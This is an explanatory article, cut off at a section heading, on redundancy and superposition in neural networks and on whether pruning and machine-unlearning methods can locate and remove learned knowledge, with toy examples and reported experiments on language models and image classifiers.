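# Overparameterisation and redundancy in neural networks: can a learned concept be located and removed?

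## What redundancy is and how it can spread a concept across weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training sets these values so that the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The weights are the network's only store, so they must hold, in some form, everything a trained network can reproduce, such as the name of a capital city, a painter's style or a paragraph of a novel. Large networks have billions of weights, and many of these networks still work after an engineer deletes a good share of their weights.

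That spare capacity makes it harder to find where a network keeps one piece of knowledge and remove it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) lists privacy, copyright and safety among the reasons researchers and organisations have wanted to do this. Several parts of a network can carry the same knowledge, so removing one may leave the others. In the same network, one part can also carry several pieces of knowledge, and removing it damages some that nobody wanted to change. A network that still holds an answer but has stopped giving it can also behave exactly like one that never had it.

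### The parts of a network

A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The most common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the neuron's activation. A layer is a row of neurons that receive the same inputs.

Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Each training step computes how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly (the gradient), then moves all the weights a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step many times. Nothing in plain gradient descent favours keeping a fact in one place.

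Most language models are transformers, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and a stack of blocks adds to it one after another. Each block has attention heads, which move information from one token's stream to another's, and an MLP layer, which works within the stream of a single token. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a head brings "Golden Gate" into the stream of the token "Bridge", and an MLP layer then combines the two into the idea of the Golden Gate Bridge.

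Each neuron in an MLP layer has a set of outgoing weights, called its value vector. The layer multiplies each value vector by its neuron's activation and adds the total to the residual stream. Because every component writes into the same running sum, it is hard to trace later behaviour back to any single neuron. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) notes this difficulty for attention components as well.

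### What "overparameterised" means

The word "overparameterised" has a strict and a loose sense. The strict sense concerns the training data. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk, 2021) calls a model overparameterised if it is complex enough to fit its training examples exactly, including their noise, and training actually makes it do so. In a linear model this typically means having more adjustable parameters than examples, in which case infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data exactly. Classical statistics predicted that such models would do badly on new data, but they often do well. In some settings the error on new data falls again as parameters are added past the point of exact fit, which is one reason engineers stopped worrying about size.

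*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) gives several definitions of overparameterisation even in the strict sense: far more parameters than training examples, the ability to fit arbitrary data, or a training set that is small relative to a standard measure of the model's flexibility. It also notes that counting parameters has a weakness, because the same family of functions can be written with different numbers of them.

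Loosely, a network is overparameterised if it has more weights than its task needs. *Over-parameterization* (2022) makes this testable by counting a model as overparameterised if it can still reach near-zero training loss after losing some of its parameters. This definition depends on the model and the task, not on the size of the training set.

Large language models need not meet the strict definition of overparameterisation. Developers often train them in one or a few passes over an enormous text collection, and the loss need not come near zero. Dar and colleagues therefore do not treat language-model pretraining as a standard case, though they add that such models can still memorise a substantial amount. The training data can also far outnumber the parameters. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, collected published figures for 257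 base models and found that the median dense model of one to ten billion parameters was trained on 1,040 tokens per parameter. These models can still have redundancy, and a very small network shows why.

### One function, many sets of weights

Take a network whose k weights all multiply the same input:

f(x) = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)x

The task is to output x unchanged. The error depends only on the sum of the weights, so the gradient is the same for every weight. If all k weights start at zero, they rise together until each reaches 1/k and their sum is 1. But any other set of weights that sums to 1 computes the same function. For example, w₁ could be 1 with the rest at zero, or w₁ could be 10 and w₂ could be −9 with the rest at zero. Gradient descent from zero reaches the even split because it finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, as Dar and colleagues explain for linear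 models in general. From a random start, training adds the same amount to every weight, so their initial differences remain.

A million noisy examples would give a very precise estimate of the sum but no information about how it is split between the weights. With four weights and a million examples, this network doesn't meet the strict definition of overparameterised, but it is still redundant.

Now let k be 4, so that each trained weight is 0.25. Deleting one weight removes a quarter of the output and leaves 0.75x. Changing only w₁ to −0.75 removes the output entirely, because the four weights then sum to zero and the network outputs zero for every input. The other three weights are unchanged and still contribute 0.75x, which w₁ cancels.

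| Weights (w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄) | Output | Output after deleting w₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Trained: 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | x | 0.75x |
| Same function, all in one weight: 1, 0, 0, 0 | x | 0 |
| Edited: −0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0.75x |
| Wiped: 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show the difference between suppression, which stops knowledge from showing in the outputs, and erasure, which removes it from the weights. The edited network and the wiped network compute the same function, so no input can tell them apart. Someone with access to the weights can, because deleting w₁ from the edited network restores three quarters of the output without any training. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* when they ask whether a method removes a concept or only inhibits its expression.

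The edit is also very weak evidence of where the knowledge was stored, because changing w₂, w₃ or w₄ to −0.75 would have worked equally well. Even if w₁ held all the knowledge and the other weights were zero, setting w₂ to −1 would bring the output to zero. An edit succeeds at any weight that can change the output enough, whether or not that weight stored any of the knowledge.

### What the example leaves out, and a second layer

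The edited network relearns its task no faster than the wiped one, even though three of its four weights are already right. Both networks start with a sum of zero, and every weight moves at a rate set by the gap between the current sum and 1, whatever the weight's own value, so both recover along the same curve. The edited network ends at −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, which works perfectly but still shows the effect of the edit. The duplicated-weight network therefore illustrates hidden leftovers reasonably well, but it is a bad guide to relearning tests, in which an evaluator trains a network further after a removal and watches how quickly the knowledge returns.

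A second layer changes this. Let each of the four paths from input to output pass through two weights:

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + v₃u₃ + v₄u₄)x

Here uᵢ carries the input to neuron i and vᵢ carries its activation to the output. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how linear networks like this one train. If S is the sum in the brackets and inputs are scaled to a mean square of 1, gradient descent moves vᵢ at the rate uᵢ(1 − S) and uᵢ at the rate vᵢ(1 − S), so each weight's gradient contains the other weight on its path as a factor. If all eight weights start small and equal, training takes each to 0.5, since four products of 0.25 sum to 1.

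Suppose an editor now sets every vᵢ to zero. The output vanishes, but the uᵢ are still 0.5, so when retraining starts, each vᵢ climbs at a rate of 0.5. In a fresh network with all its weights at 0.01, each vᵢ would start climbing at a rate of about 0.01, fifty times more slowly, though the gap narrows as the fresh network's weights grow. Measured as learning rate times number of steps, the edited network takes about 1.5 units to recover 90 per cent of the output, and the fresh one takes about 5. The editor could instead cancel the output, as before, by setting v₁ to −1.5 and leaving every other weight at 0.5. The output then starts to return four times as fast as it does with every vᵢ at zero, because more large weights remain to multiply the gradients. If the editor sets all eight weights to exactly zero, every gradient is zero and the network cannot relearn unless some weights are first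 moved off zero.

Fast relearning is therefore evidence that something survived removal, but it doesn't identify what. The surviving uᵢ would speed up training towards −x just as much as towards x, because they help with learning anything that depends on the input. Only a comparison can show whether the speedup is specific to the removed knowledge. *Lost but not erased* (2026) makes such a comparison for speech models that switched languages during training. They relearned the lost language faster than control models that had switched from a different one, and the advantage disappeared once the researchers cut out the earliest layers.

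### Redundancy, entanglement and superposition

Redundancy, as in the four-weight network, means that several parts carry the same information or function, so losing one has little effect. Entanglement, by contrast, means that different pieces of knowledge share the same weights or internal representations. A three-weight network can have both. Suppose the strength of its answer to question A is w₁ + w₂, the strength of its answer to an unrelated question B is w₂ + w₃, and both should equal 1. Gradient descent starting from zero sets w₁ and w₃ to one third and the shared weight w₂ to two thirds, because w₂ is updated for both questions.

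Setting w₁ to −2/3 makes the answer to A zero and leaves the answer to B at 1, so any test of outputs would show that A had been removed without affecting B. But the shared weight, w₂, still holds two thirds of what the network had learned about A. Erasing that as well would mean setting both w₁ and w₂ to zero, which would also remove two thirds of B. Training on B alone could repair B, but it would raise w₂ to one third and so restore a third of A, even without any examples of A.

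Superposition is one way for representations to overlap. Researchers who study the insides of networks usually assume that a feature (some property of the input, such as "is written in French") corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when there are more features than that by training small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent,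 it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Overlapping directions cause interference, so when one feature is active, its neighbours seem slightly active too. Sparse features are rarely active at the same time, and the ReLU can remove some of the interference, so the benefit of representing more features outweighs the interference that remains. This tradeoff is much better in high dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

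The pentagon already has many features per dimension and several dimensions per feature. If one of its corners lies on the first axis, the first dimension responds to all five features, and distinguishing four of the five from the rest requires both dimensions. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) likewise describes superposition as one feature spread over several neurons while each neuron mixes several features.

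Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and represents 5,000 features, each as a random pattern of contributions from every neuron, equal in size and random in sign. Random patterns are enough to make directions nearly perpendicular, as *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out. Two such patterns typically overlap by about 0.03, on a scale where a feature overlaps with itself by 1. With twenty other features active, the stray signal is roughly 0.14 against a true signal of 1, which a later layer can filter out. Each feature is spread evenly across all 1,000 neurons, so deleting one neuron weakens every feature by a thousandth. The layer therefore tolerates small damage even though it has five times as many features as neurons. But because every neuron contributes to every feature, deleting neurons cannot remove one feature and leave the rest intact.

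A feature in superposition can still be removed if an editor knows its direction. Subtracting that direction from the layer's activations also weakens any other feature by about a thousandth. In a trained network, however, the features are usually unknown and have to be estimated. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the methods that estimate them from activations or weights, and the many documented ways in which the estimates go wrong. Subtracting a direction from the activations also leaves the weights that produced it unchanged.

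A neuron can respond to several features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The simplest way this can happen is by rotation. If two features point along the diagonals of a plane whose axes are the activations of two neurons, the features are at right angles and do not interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions rather than by what single neurons respond to. Under their definition, the directions must overlap, and one decoder must still recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

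Random initialisation can also lead a neuron to respond to unrelated features, an effect called incidental polysemanticity. The research report *Incidental polysemanticity* starts from the observation that training tends to amplify whichever neuron initially correlates best with a feature. Two features may have the same best neuron by chance. With m neurons, the probability of this is 1/m for any given pair, so 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons produce about 50 such collisions, even though there are ten neurons for every feature. Some resolve during training. In the report's toy network, the collisions that last are those where one feature drives the neuron up and the other drives it down. Collisions become rare only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features.

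I would be a stretch to read this straight across to large models.

The toy network had an uncommon penalty on activations, which pushed each feature towards a single neuron, and its training data never showed two features together. One reader objected that the effect would probably disappear if features often appeared together. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely do so in practice. Nobody in that exchange could say how much of the mixing in real networks comes from chance and how much from crowding.

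### Three senses of "where"

Localisation means identifying a limited part of a network that is related to a piece of knowledge. The term can cover three different claims. The first is that a simple decoder can recover the information from that part's activations alone. The second is that intervening on that part, for instance by ablating it (switching it off or replacing it), changes the network's behaviour. The third is that editing the weights there changes the knowledge.

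Adding one neuron to the two-layer network makes the reading, ablation and editing tests disagree about where the knowledge is. The new neuron has an incoming weight u₅ of 1 and an outgoing weight v₅ of 0. Its activation is a copy of x, which is the complete answer, so the reading test places the knowledge in this neuron. Switching the neuron off changes nothing, because its outgoing weight is 0, so the ablation test finds no knowledge there. But setting v₅ to −1 cancels the other four paths and makes the network's output zero, so the editing test agrees with the reading test.

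Whether a feature can be read from a network depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues describe two rare features stored in a single dimension, which a ReLU decoder recovers almost perfectly while every linear decoder misses at least half the variation in each. Ablation can also miss parts that contribute to the output. Suppose the four-weight network outputs "yes" whenever its weights sum to more than 0.6. Deleting any one weight leaves a sum of 0.75, so the output is still "yes", and an experimenter who tested the weights one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

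A successful edit at one location does not, on its own, show that the edit had to be made there or that it would have worked less well elsewhere. Yet *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that many studies check a proposed location by changing the network there and seeing whether its behaviour follows. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this kind of evidence in a language model by searching for the best possible edit at a given location. In their example, the usual evidence for a location looked strong. But as in the four-weight network, edits elsewhere could also work, and the best edits at randomly chosen locations could be as effective as adjusting the full model.

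### What unlearning is supposed to achieve

Unlearning means changing a trained network so that it lacks specified knowledge but keeps the rest. *MUBox* (2025) states these two aims in terms of data, as erasing the information in the forget set and keeping performance on the retain set and on ordinary test data. Either aim is trivial alone, because wiping every weight achieves the first and leaving the network unchanged achieves the second.

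The usual standard for success is a model that never saw the forget set. In exact unlearning, the altered model is statistically indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on only the retain set. This standard applies to the weights as well as the outputs, and the edited four-weight network fails it because a network that had never seen the task would still have all its weights at zero. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers apply the word "unlearning" too freely, uses the same standard. It describes lowering the probability of an answer, overwriting it and training the model to refuse as different operations with different goals, though they may be useful.

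*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, argues that truly removing a concept often requires changing all the parameters, which is difficult at scale and may harm the model. It also argues that irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee in any case. Suppression is the pragmatic alternative, and it can act on the input, the internal activations or the output. Whether it is enough depends on who holds the weights. It may be enough for a company that serves a model through a website, but once the company publishes the weights, anybody can look for the equivalent of w₁ and delete it.

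The retrained model is also an awkward reference when the target is a concept rather than a list of documents. If a hundred pages about a virus are removed, the retrained model may well learn the same facts from other pages. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish two goals. Untraining reverses the effect of particular examples, and even when done perfectly it can leave the concept in the model. Unlearning, in their narrower use of the word, also removes the wider body of knowledge or behaviour from which those examples came.

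## Pruning: how many weights a network can lose

Pruning means deleting weights from a trained network, usually by setting them to zero. The share of weights set to zero is the network's sparsity. Most of the evidence that networks have redundant weights comes from pruning. Engineers prune to make networks smaller and faster, so they normally report the damage as an average over many inputs. A network can do well on that average even after completely losing a particular fact.

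### The cost of deleting one weight

In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla estimated what deleting a weight would do to the loss without carrying out the deletion. If a weight changes by a small amount δ, the loss changes by roughly

gδ + ½hδ²

Here g is the gradient and h is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weight changes. Training has already brought g close to zero, so only the second term matters. Deleting a weight of size w means δ = −w, which raises the loss by ½hw². *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to language models with billions of weights.

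Deleting a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 0.02 raises the loss by 0.0025. Deleting a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 2 raises it by 0.01, four times as much, although the weight is a fifth of the size. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights first, so it would wrongly remove the second weight before the first.

The formula also leaves out interactions between weights. Suppose two weights do the same job, the loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², and training has set both to 0.5. Deleting either one raises the loss by 0.125, but deleting both raises it by 0.5, twice the sum of the separate increases. With a hundred duplicates of 0.01 each, the separate increases add up to only 0.005, but deleting all of them still raises the loss by 0.5. Testing one weight at a time therefore understates what duplicates jointly store. It can also overstate it. If w₁ is 10 and w₂ is −9, deleting the first raises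 the loss by 50 and deleting the second raises it by 40.5, but deleting both raises it by only 0.5.

A pruner may also adjust the weights it keeps. After deleting one of the two duplicates, it can raise the other from 0.5 to 1 so that the deletion doesn't increase the loss. The remaining weight then does the whole job, and deleting it would increase the loss by 0.5 instead of 0.125. Pruning with adjustment therefore measures how few weights can do a job, but doesn't show which weights did it before pruning.

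### Early evidence

Denil, Shakibi and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning*, trained several networks by learning a small number of weights and predicting the rest from them. In the best case they predicted more than 95 per cent of the weights with no drop in accuracy. *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* (2026) accepts this as support for substantial redundancy, but adds that the predictors and the choice of learned weights depended on the task. A network may also still need the weights that can be predicted. If an edge detector's weights vary smoothly across an image patch, a few of them are enough to predict the others, but the detector still needs all of them to work.

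Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis in 2018. It holds that a large, randomly initialised network contains a much smaller one that could do about as well if trained alone from the same starting weights. Researchers look for these "tickets" by alternating between pruning and retraining. The hypothesis is about how many weights a network needs to learn a task. It doesn't imply that the full network, once trained, keeps its knowledge in the ticket, because the ticket learns the task from scratch.

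### Half the weights of a language model

Retraining the first very large language models after pruning was too expensive, so Frantar and Alistarh (2023) developed SparseGPT, a method that prunes without retraining. It works through the network one layer at a time, using 128 passages of ordinary web text. In each layer it deletes the weights whose removal would change the layer's output least, and after each deletion it adjusts some of the remaining weights to make up for the error.

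They tested it on OPT-175B, a model from Meta with 175 billion parameters. They mainly measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Deleting half the weights changed perplexity from 8.35 to 8.21, a slight improvement, and the model could lose 60 per cent with little harm. The number of weights it could lose depended on the method, however. Magnitude pruning noticeably damaged the same model beyond 10 per cent, and at 50 per cent it raised perplexity above 40,000.

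Pruning harmed larger models less. With half its weights removed, the smallest OPT model, which has 125 million parameters, rose in perplexity from 27.66 to 36.85. Frantar and Alistarh speculate that overparameterisation explains the trend, but did not test this.

### Up to 99 per cent, with retraining

Jang and colleagues pruned much further by allowing more training. They deleted weights in 50 rounds and trained the network between rounds, on 524 million tokens in all. They scored each weight by ½hw², using a running average of squared gradients to estimate the curvature. This score undervalues duplicates in the way described above, but repeated rounds can correct that. Once one duplicate has been deleted, training strengthens the other, and its score in the next round reflects the full increase in loss that deleting it would cause. Deleting 90 per cent of the weights of LLaMA-2-7B, another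 Meta model, gave a perplexity of 11.60 when done gradually and 14.11 when done in a single step with the same score. Jang and colleagues attribute the difference to the jump in loss that a single step causes.

The table gives their results for LLaMA-2-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The multiple-choice column averages seven tests of reading, science and common sense. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and NQ-Open contains short factual questions that the model must answer without any text to consult.

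| Weights deleted | LLaMA-2-7B perplexity | LLaMA-2-7B multiple choice (%) | Qwen3-8B GSM8K (%) | Qwen3-8B NQ-Open (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 59.7 | 87.6 | 25.9 |
| 70% | 7.52 | 52.1 | 28.1 | 14.4 |
| 90% | 11.60 | 42.3 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 95% | 13.48 | 39.7 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 99% | 19.67 | 37.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

With 99 per cent of its weights removed, the model still produces plausible next words. Its perplexity of 19.67 is impressive, given that SparseGPT without retraining reaches 5,619 with 95 per cent removed. But random guessing would score about 36 per cent on the multiple-choice tests, so the model has lost nearly everything they measure. Some of its remaining ability to predict words may come from the extra training text rather than from what the surviving weights already held.

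Jang and colleagues also compared pruned models with ordinary small ones. OPT-1.3B with 90.5 per cent of its weights deleted had about as many weights left as the intact OPT-125M, and its perplexity was slightly better, at 25.23 against 27.60. That is useful for engineers, but it is poor evidence that the deleted weights were copies of the rest.

### Removing whole layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted entire transformer blocks. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so removing a run of consecutive blocks that barely changes the stream should do little harm to the model's performance. They measured the angle between the stream before and after every run of a given length, removed the run with the smallest angle, and connected the blocks on either side. A small amount of further training, which they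 call healing, then repaired the mismatch between the newly connected blocks.

The blocks whose removal did the least damage were mostly deep ones, close to the output but not the very last. As more layers were removed, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, stayed roughly flat and then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. This happened after removing about 45 to 55 per cent of the layers in LLaMA-2 models, 35 per cent in Mistral 7B, 25 per cent in Phi-2 and 20 per cent in the Qwen family. Scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell with any amount of removal. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers probably play a critical role in storing knowledge, while deeper ones matter more for reasoning.

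Later models may be less redundant. *GPTailor* (2025) reports that removing 24.6 per cent of Llama-3-8B with another layer-removal method, ShortGPT, lowered its MMLU score from 64.7 to 36.1. This is consistent with Gromov and colleagues' guess that parameters would be less redundant in models trained for longer relative to their size, but the two experiments also used different methods.

Deleting individual weights gave a different result about which layers a model can do without. When Frantar and Alistarh pruned weights in two thirds of the layers of OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, they got the best accuracy by leaving the last third unpruned. Removing a layer can apparently do little harm in one experiment even though the layer is among the most sensitive in another, so neither result reliably shows where the knowledge is.

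A layer that can be removed does not necessarily duplicate another layer. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured how skipping one layer changes the computations in later layers. Nearly every layer mattered for predicting the current token, but layers in the second half depended very little on one another. Deeper models seemed to spread the same kind of computation over more layers, each making a smaller adjustment. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same underuse of depth across model sizes, training strategies and tasks, though its measures were somewhat unstable.

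Another possible cause is the design of the transformer. *Void in Language Models* (2025) cites the explanation that a common way of rescaling the residual stream lets its variance grow with depth, until deep blocks pass their input on almost unchanged. Such a block can be removed because it does little, even if no other block duplicates its contents.

### What pruning loses first

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, tested recall of facts from training separately from use of information in the prompt, two abilities that ordinary benchmarks mix together. They pruned six models of up to 33 billion parameters without retraining and measured the sparsity at which accuracy had fallen by 5 per cent of its original value. Accuracy on trivia questions with no supporting text fell that far at 30 per cent sparsity. The same drop took 50 to 60 per cent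 sparsity when the prompt contained the answer, and 70 per cent when it contained a made-up answer that the model had to use in place of the true one. Smaller models trained from scratch showed the same pattern, so facts seem to need more weights than this kind of reading does, whether a network is pruned or trained small.

How much a model forgets also depends on which weights it loses. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) compared two ways of deleting about 43 per cent of the weights in Qwen3-8B. A fixed pattern that zeroes four weights in every eight cut accuracy on FreebaseQA, a set of factual questions, from 50.6 to 1.3 per cent. When an AI agent guided the pruning, accuracy fell only to 25.2 per cent.

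Pruning can damage some skills more than factual recall. Jang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B at 70 per cent sparsity kept over half its score on factual questions but only a third of its score in mathematics. One of its answers set out the arithmetic correctly but left out a step of the problem. Long calculations are fragile because one mistake makes the answer wrong. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the skills that survived were mostly finding and applying information already in the prompt.

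Pruning seems to reduce accuracy more for rare items than for common ones. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) trained simple classifiers to read each word's part of speech from the activations of pruned language models. Accuracy held steady up to about 40 per cent sparsity for words common in the classifiers' training data, but fell sooner for rare ones. Part of that gap could come from the classifiers rather than from pruning. At 70 per cent sparsity, however, accuracy fell further for words that were also rare in the language model's training data than for words that were common there.

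The deletion formula gives a reason to expect this, because it uses curvature averaged over the data. Suppose a weight of 1 matters for only one example in 10,000, and the curvature on that example is 10. Deleting the weight raises the loss on that example by 5, which probably destroys the answer. But the average curvature is only 0.001, so the formula predicts an average increase in loss of 0.0005. A pruner would therefore delete this weight long before one that helps a little with every example, even if no other weight held the same information.

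### Deleting memorised text by its curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues used this effect in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). Earlier research had found that the loss around a single memorised example is sharply curved, so a small change to the right weights destroys the memory. Merullo and colleagues argued that the sharp directions differ between examples, so their curvature nearly vanishes when averaged over many examples, while directions that many inputs share keep a moderate curvature. Deleting the directions that are flattest in this average should therefore remove recitation and spare general skills.

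They ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. For each MLP weight matrix W, they recorded the activations going in and the gradients coming back at the output. They then found the main directions of variation in each, vⱼ for the activations and uᵢ for the gradients, and rewrote the matrix as a sum of components:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

They estimated each component's curvature by multiplying the strength of variation along uᵢ by the strength along vⱼ. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They did this to two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

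Before the edit, the model could continue 99.9 per cent of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards it could continue 3.4 per cent of them, and 16.1 per cent of a separate set of famous quotations. Another method, BalancedSubnet, which learns from a forget set which weights to delete, left the model able to continue 6.0 per cent of the passages but 60 per cent of the quotations, which were not in its forget set. Perplexity on other text rose from 19.04 to 22.84.

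Curvature may not explain the whole effect. Merullo and colleagues also reduced each matrix by singular value decomposition, which ranks components by their size in the matrix and uses no data. On the 7B model this worked about as well, leaving 3.0 per cent of the passages and 17.5 per cent of the quotations. The curvature method had a clearer advantage on the 1B model, where it left 27.7 per cent of the quotations and singular value decomposition left 39.6 per cent.

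The edit affected some abilities more than others. The edited 7B model kept 95 to 106 per cent of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93 to 99 per cent on questions that came with a source text, but only 74 to 86 per cent on factual questions from memory and 66 to 74 per cent on mathematics. In one GSM8K problem, it wrote out the same working as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 incorrectly, getting 220 instead of 260. Accuracy barely changed on common factual relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 per cent on one of the rarest, the chief executives of companies. Arithmetic may depend on memorised sums or on precise mechanisms that few other tasks use, and the experiment does not establish which.

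The edit separates recitation from logical reasoning fairly well, but it does not isolate any particular text, and at this level of detail it cannot separate recitation from the facts and sums that go with it. It also may not erase the text. When the researchers shifted the position of the prompts, the average length of memorised text they could extract doubled from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim full removal, and they expect that memorised data would tend to resurface after further training.

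The result was cleaner for an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues trained with random labels on a tenth of its images, which it could learn only by memorising them. The edit cut its recall of the false labels from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent and raised the share of those images it labelled correctly from 10.5 to 66.5 per cent. Evidently, the network had already learned enough to recognise most of these images before the edit, but the memorised labels had been overriding what it had learned.

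### Super weights and the limits of spare capacity

Deleting a very few weights can ruin a network that could lose billions of others with little harm. Yu and colleagues identified these "super weights" in 2025. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test in five models by zeroing the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five, from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B. In five further models they chose weights by size alone, and deleting those had no measurable effect. Either these models have no super weights or size is a bad way to find them.

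Deleting a super weight makes a network's knowledge unusable, but the weight is hardly where the network stores that knowledge. Subramanian and colleagues found that super weights are also a poor choice for editing. When they trained only the 4,096 top-ranked weights in OLMo-1B, its score on a science test fell from 60.7 per cent to 26.3 per cent, about the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised the score from 60.7 to 64.2 per cent.

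Estimates of storage capacity also count against the idea that most weights are idle. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained transformers on random data, which a model can only memorise because it has no patterns to learn. Memorisation grew with the amount of data and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li had estimated roughly 2 bits using made-up facts, as *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits in small transformers, so the figure depends on the set-up. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 2 to 3.6 gigabytes.

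In these experiments capacity rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so networks do use extra weights when there is more to memorise. A network at capacity would have to lose something to store new material, and pruning it should make it lose facts. The estimates measure distinct content, not how many copies of each item a network keeps. If training usually stored every fact in three places, the measured capacity would already be lower as a result.

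### Dispensable weights and duplicate concepts

A network that can lose half its weights doesn't necessarily store each concept at least twice. For example, two imaginary networks could each have 100 weights and store ten facts. The first keeps each fact in a single weight of 1, and its other 90 weights do nothing. The second spreads each fact over ten weights of 0.1, which add up to 1. If a pruner can adjust the surviving weights, it can remove 90 per cent of either network's weights without any loss.

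To remove one fact, however, an editor has to find one weight in the first network and ten in the second. Real networks may also have weights that matter only for rare inputs, or layers that each make a small adjustment. The fraction of weights a network can lose doesn't show which of these cases apply. To find out, an experimenter has to choose one concept and delete the parts that seem to carry it, first one at a time and then together, while checking whether other parts compensate. Even then, the concept may return when the network is retrained, as it has in experiments that pruned the neurons tied to it.

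## Image classifiers of different widths: does extra capacity help or hinder removal?

A more direct way to study spare capacity is to train networks of different sizes on the same data and then try to remove the same examples from each. In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, Alon and Dar (2025) did this with image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Unlearning usually worked best in the larger networks. However, Alon and Dar judged success by the networks' outputs, which can't show whether the information was erased or only suppressed.

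### Varying the width

Alon and Dar used two standard convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, and a simpler network with three fully connected layers. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, and each filter produces a channel, the counterpart of a neuron. They kept the number of layers fixed and varied the width (the number of channels or neurons per layer) from 2 to 100 per cent of the standard width. They called a network overparameterised if it misclassified fewer than 0.1 per cent of its training images, and underparameterised if it misclassified more than 10 per cent.

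The images came from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. Each forget set had 200 to 1,000 images from a few classes. Most images of those classes stayed in the retain set, so the task was untraining, as Triantafillou and colleagues use the term, rather than the removal of a whole concept.

Alon and Dar compared five unlearning methods:

- NegGrad+ raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set.
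- SCRUB trains a copy of the network to agree with the original on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set.
- Random labelling trains the network on the forget images with random labels, alongside the retain set.
- SalUn does the same, but changes only the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set.
- L1-sparsity ignores the forget set. It trains on the retain set with a penalty that pushes many weights towards zero.

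Alon and Dar set two goals. For privacy, an attacker who sees the network's loss on an image should not be able to tell whether the image was in the forget set or new to the network. The attacker's ideal score is therefore 50 per cent, the same as guessing. For bias removal, the network should stop giving the labels it learned from the forget set, so its error on those images should be as high as possible. Because the methods' usual settings suit networks of standard width, Alon and Dar retuned each method for every width and goal, weighing success at the goal against lost accuracy on other images. This took 64,656 unlearning runs.

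### Where extra width helped

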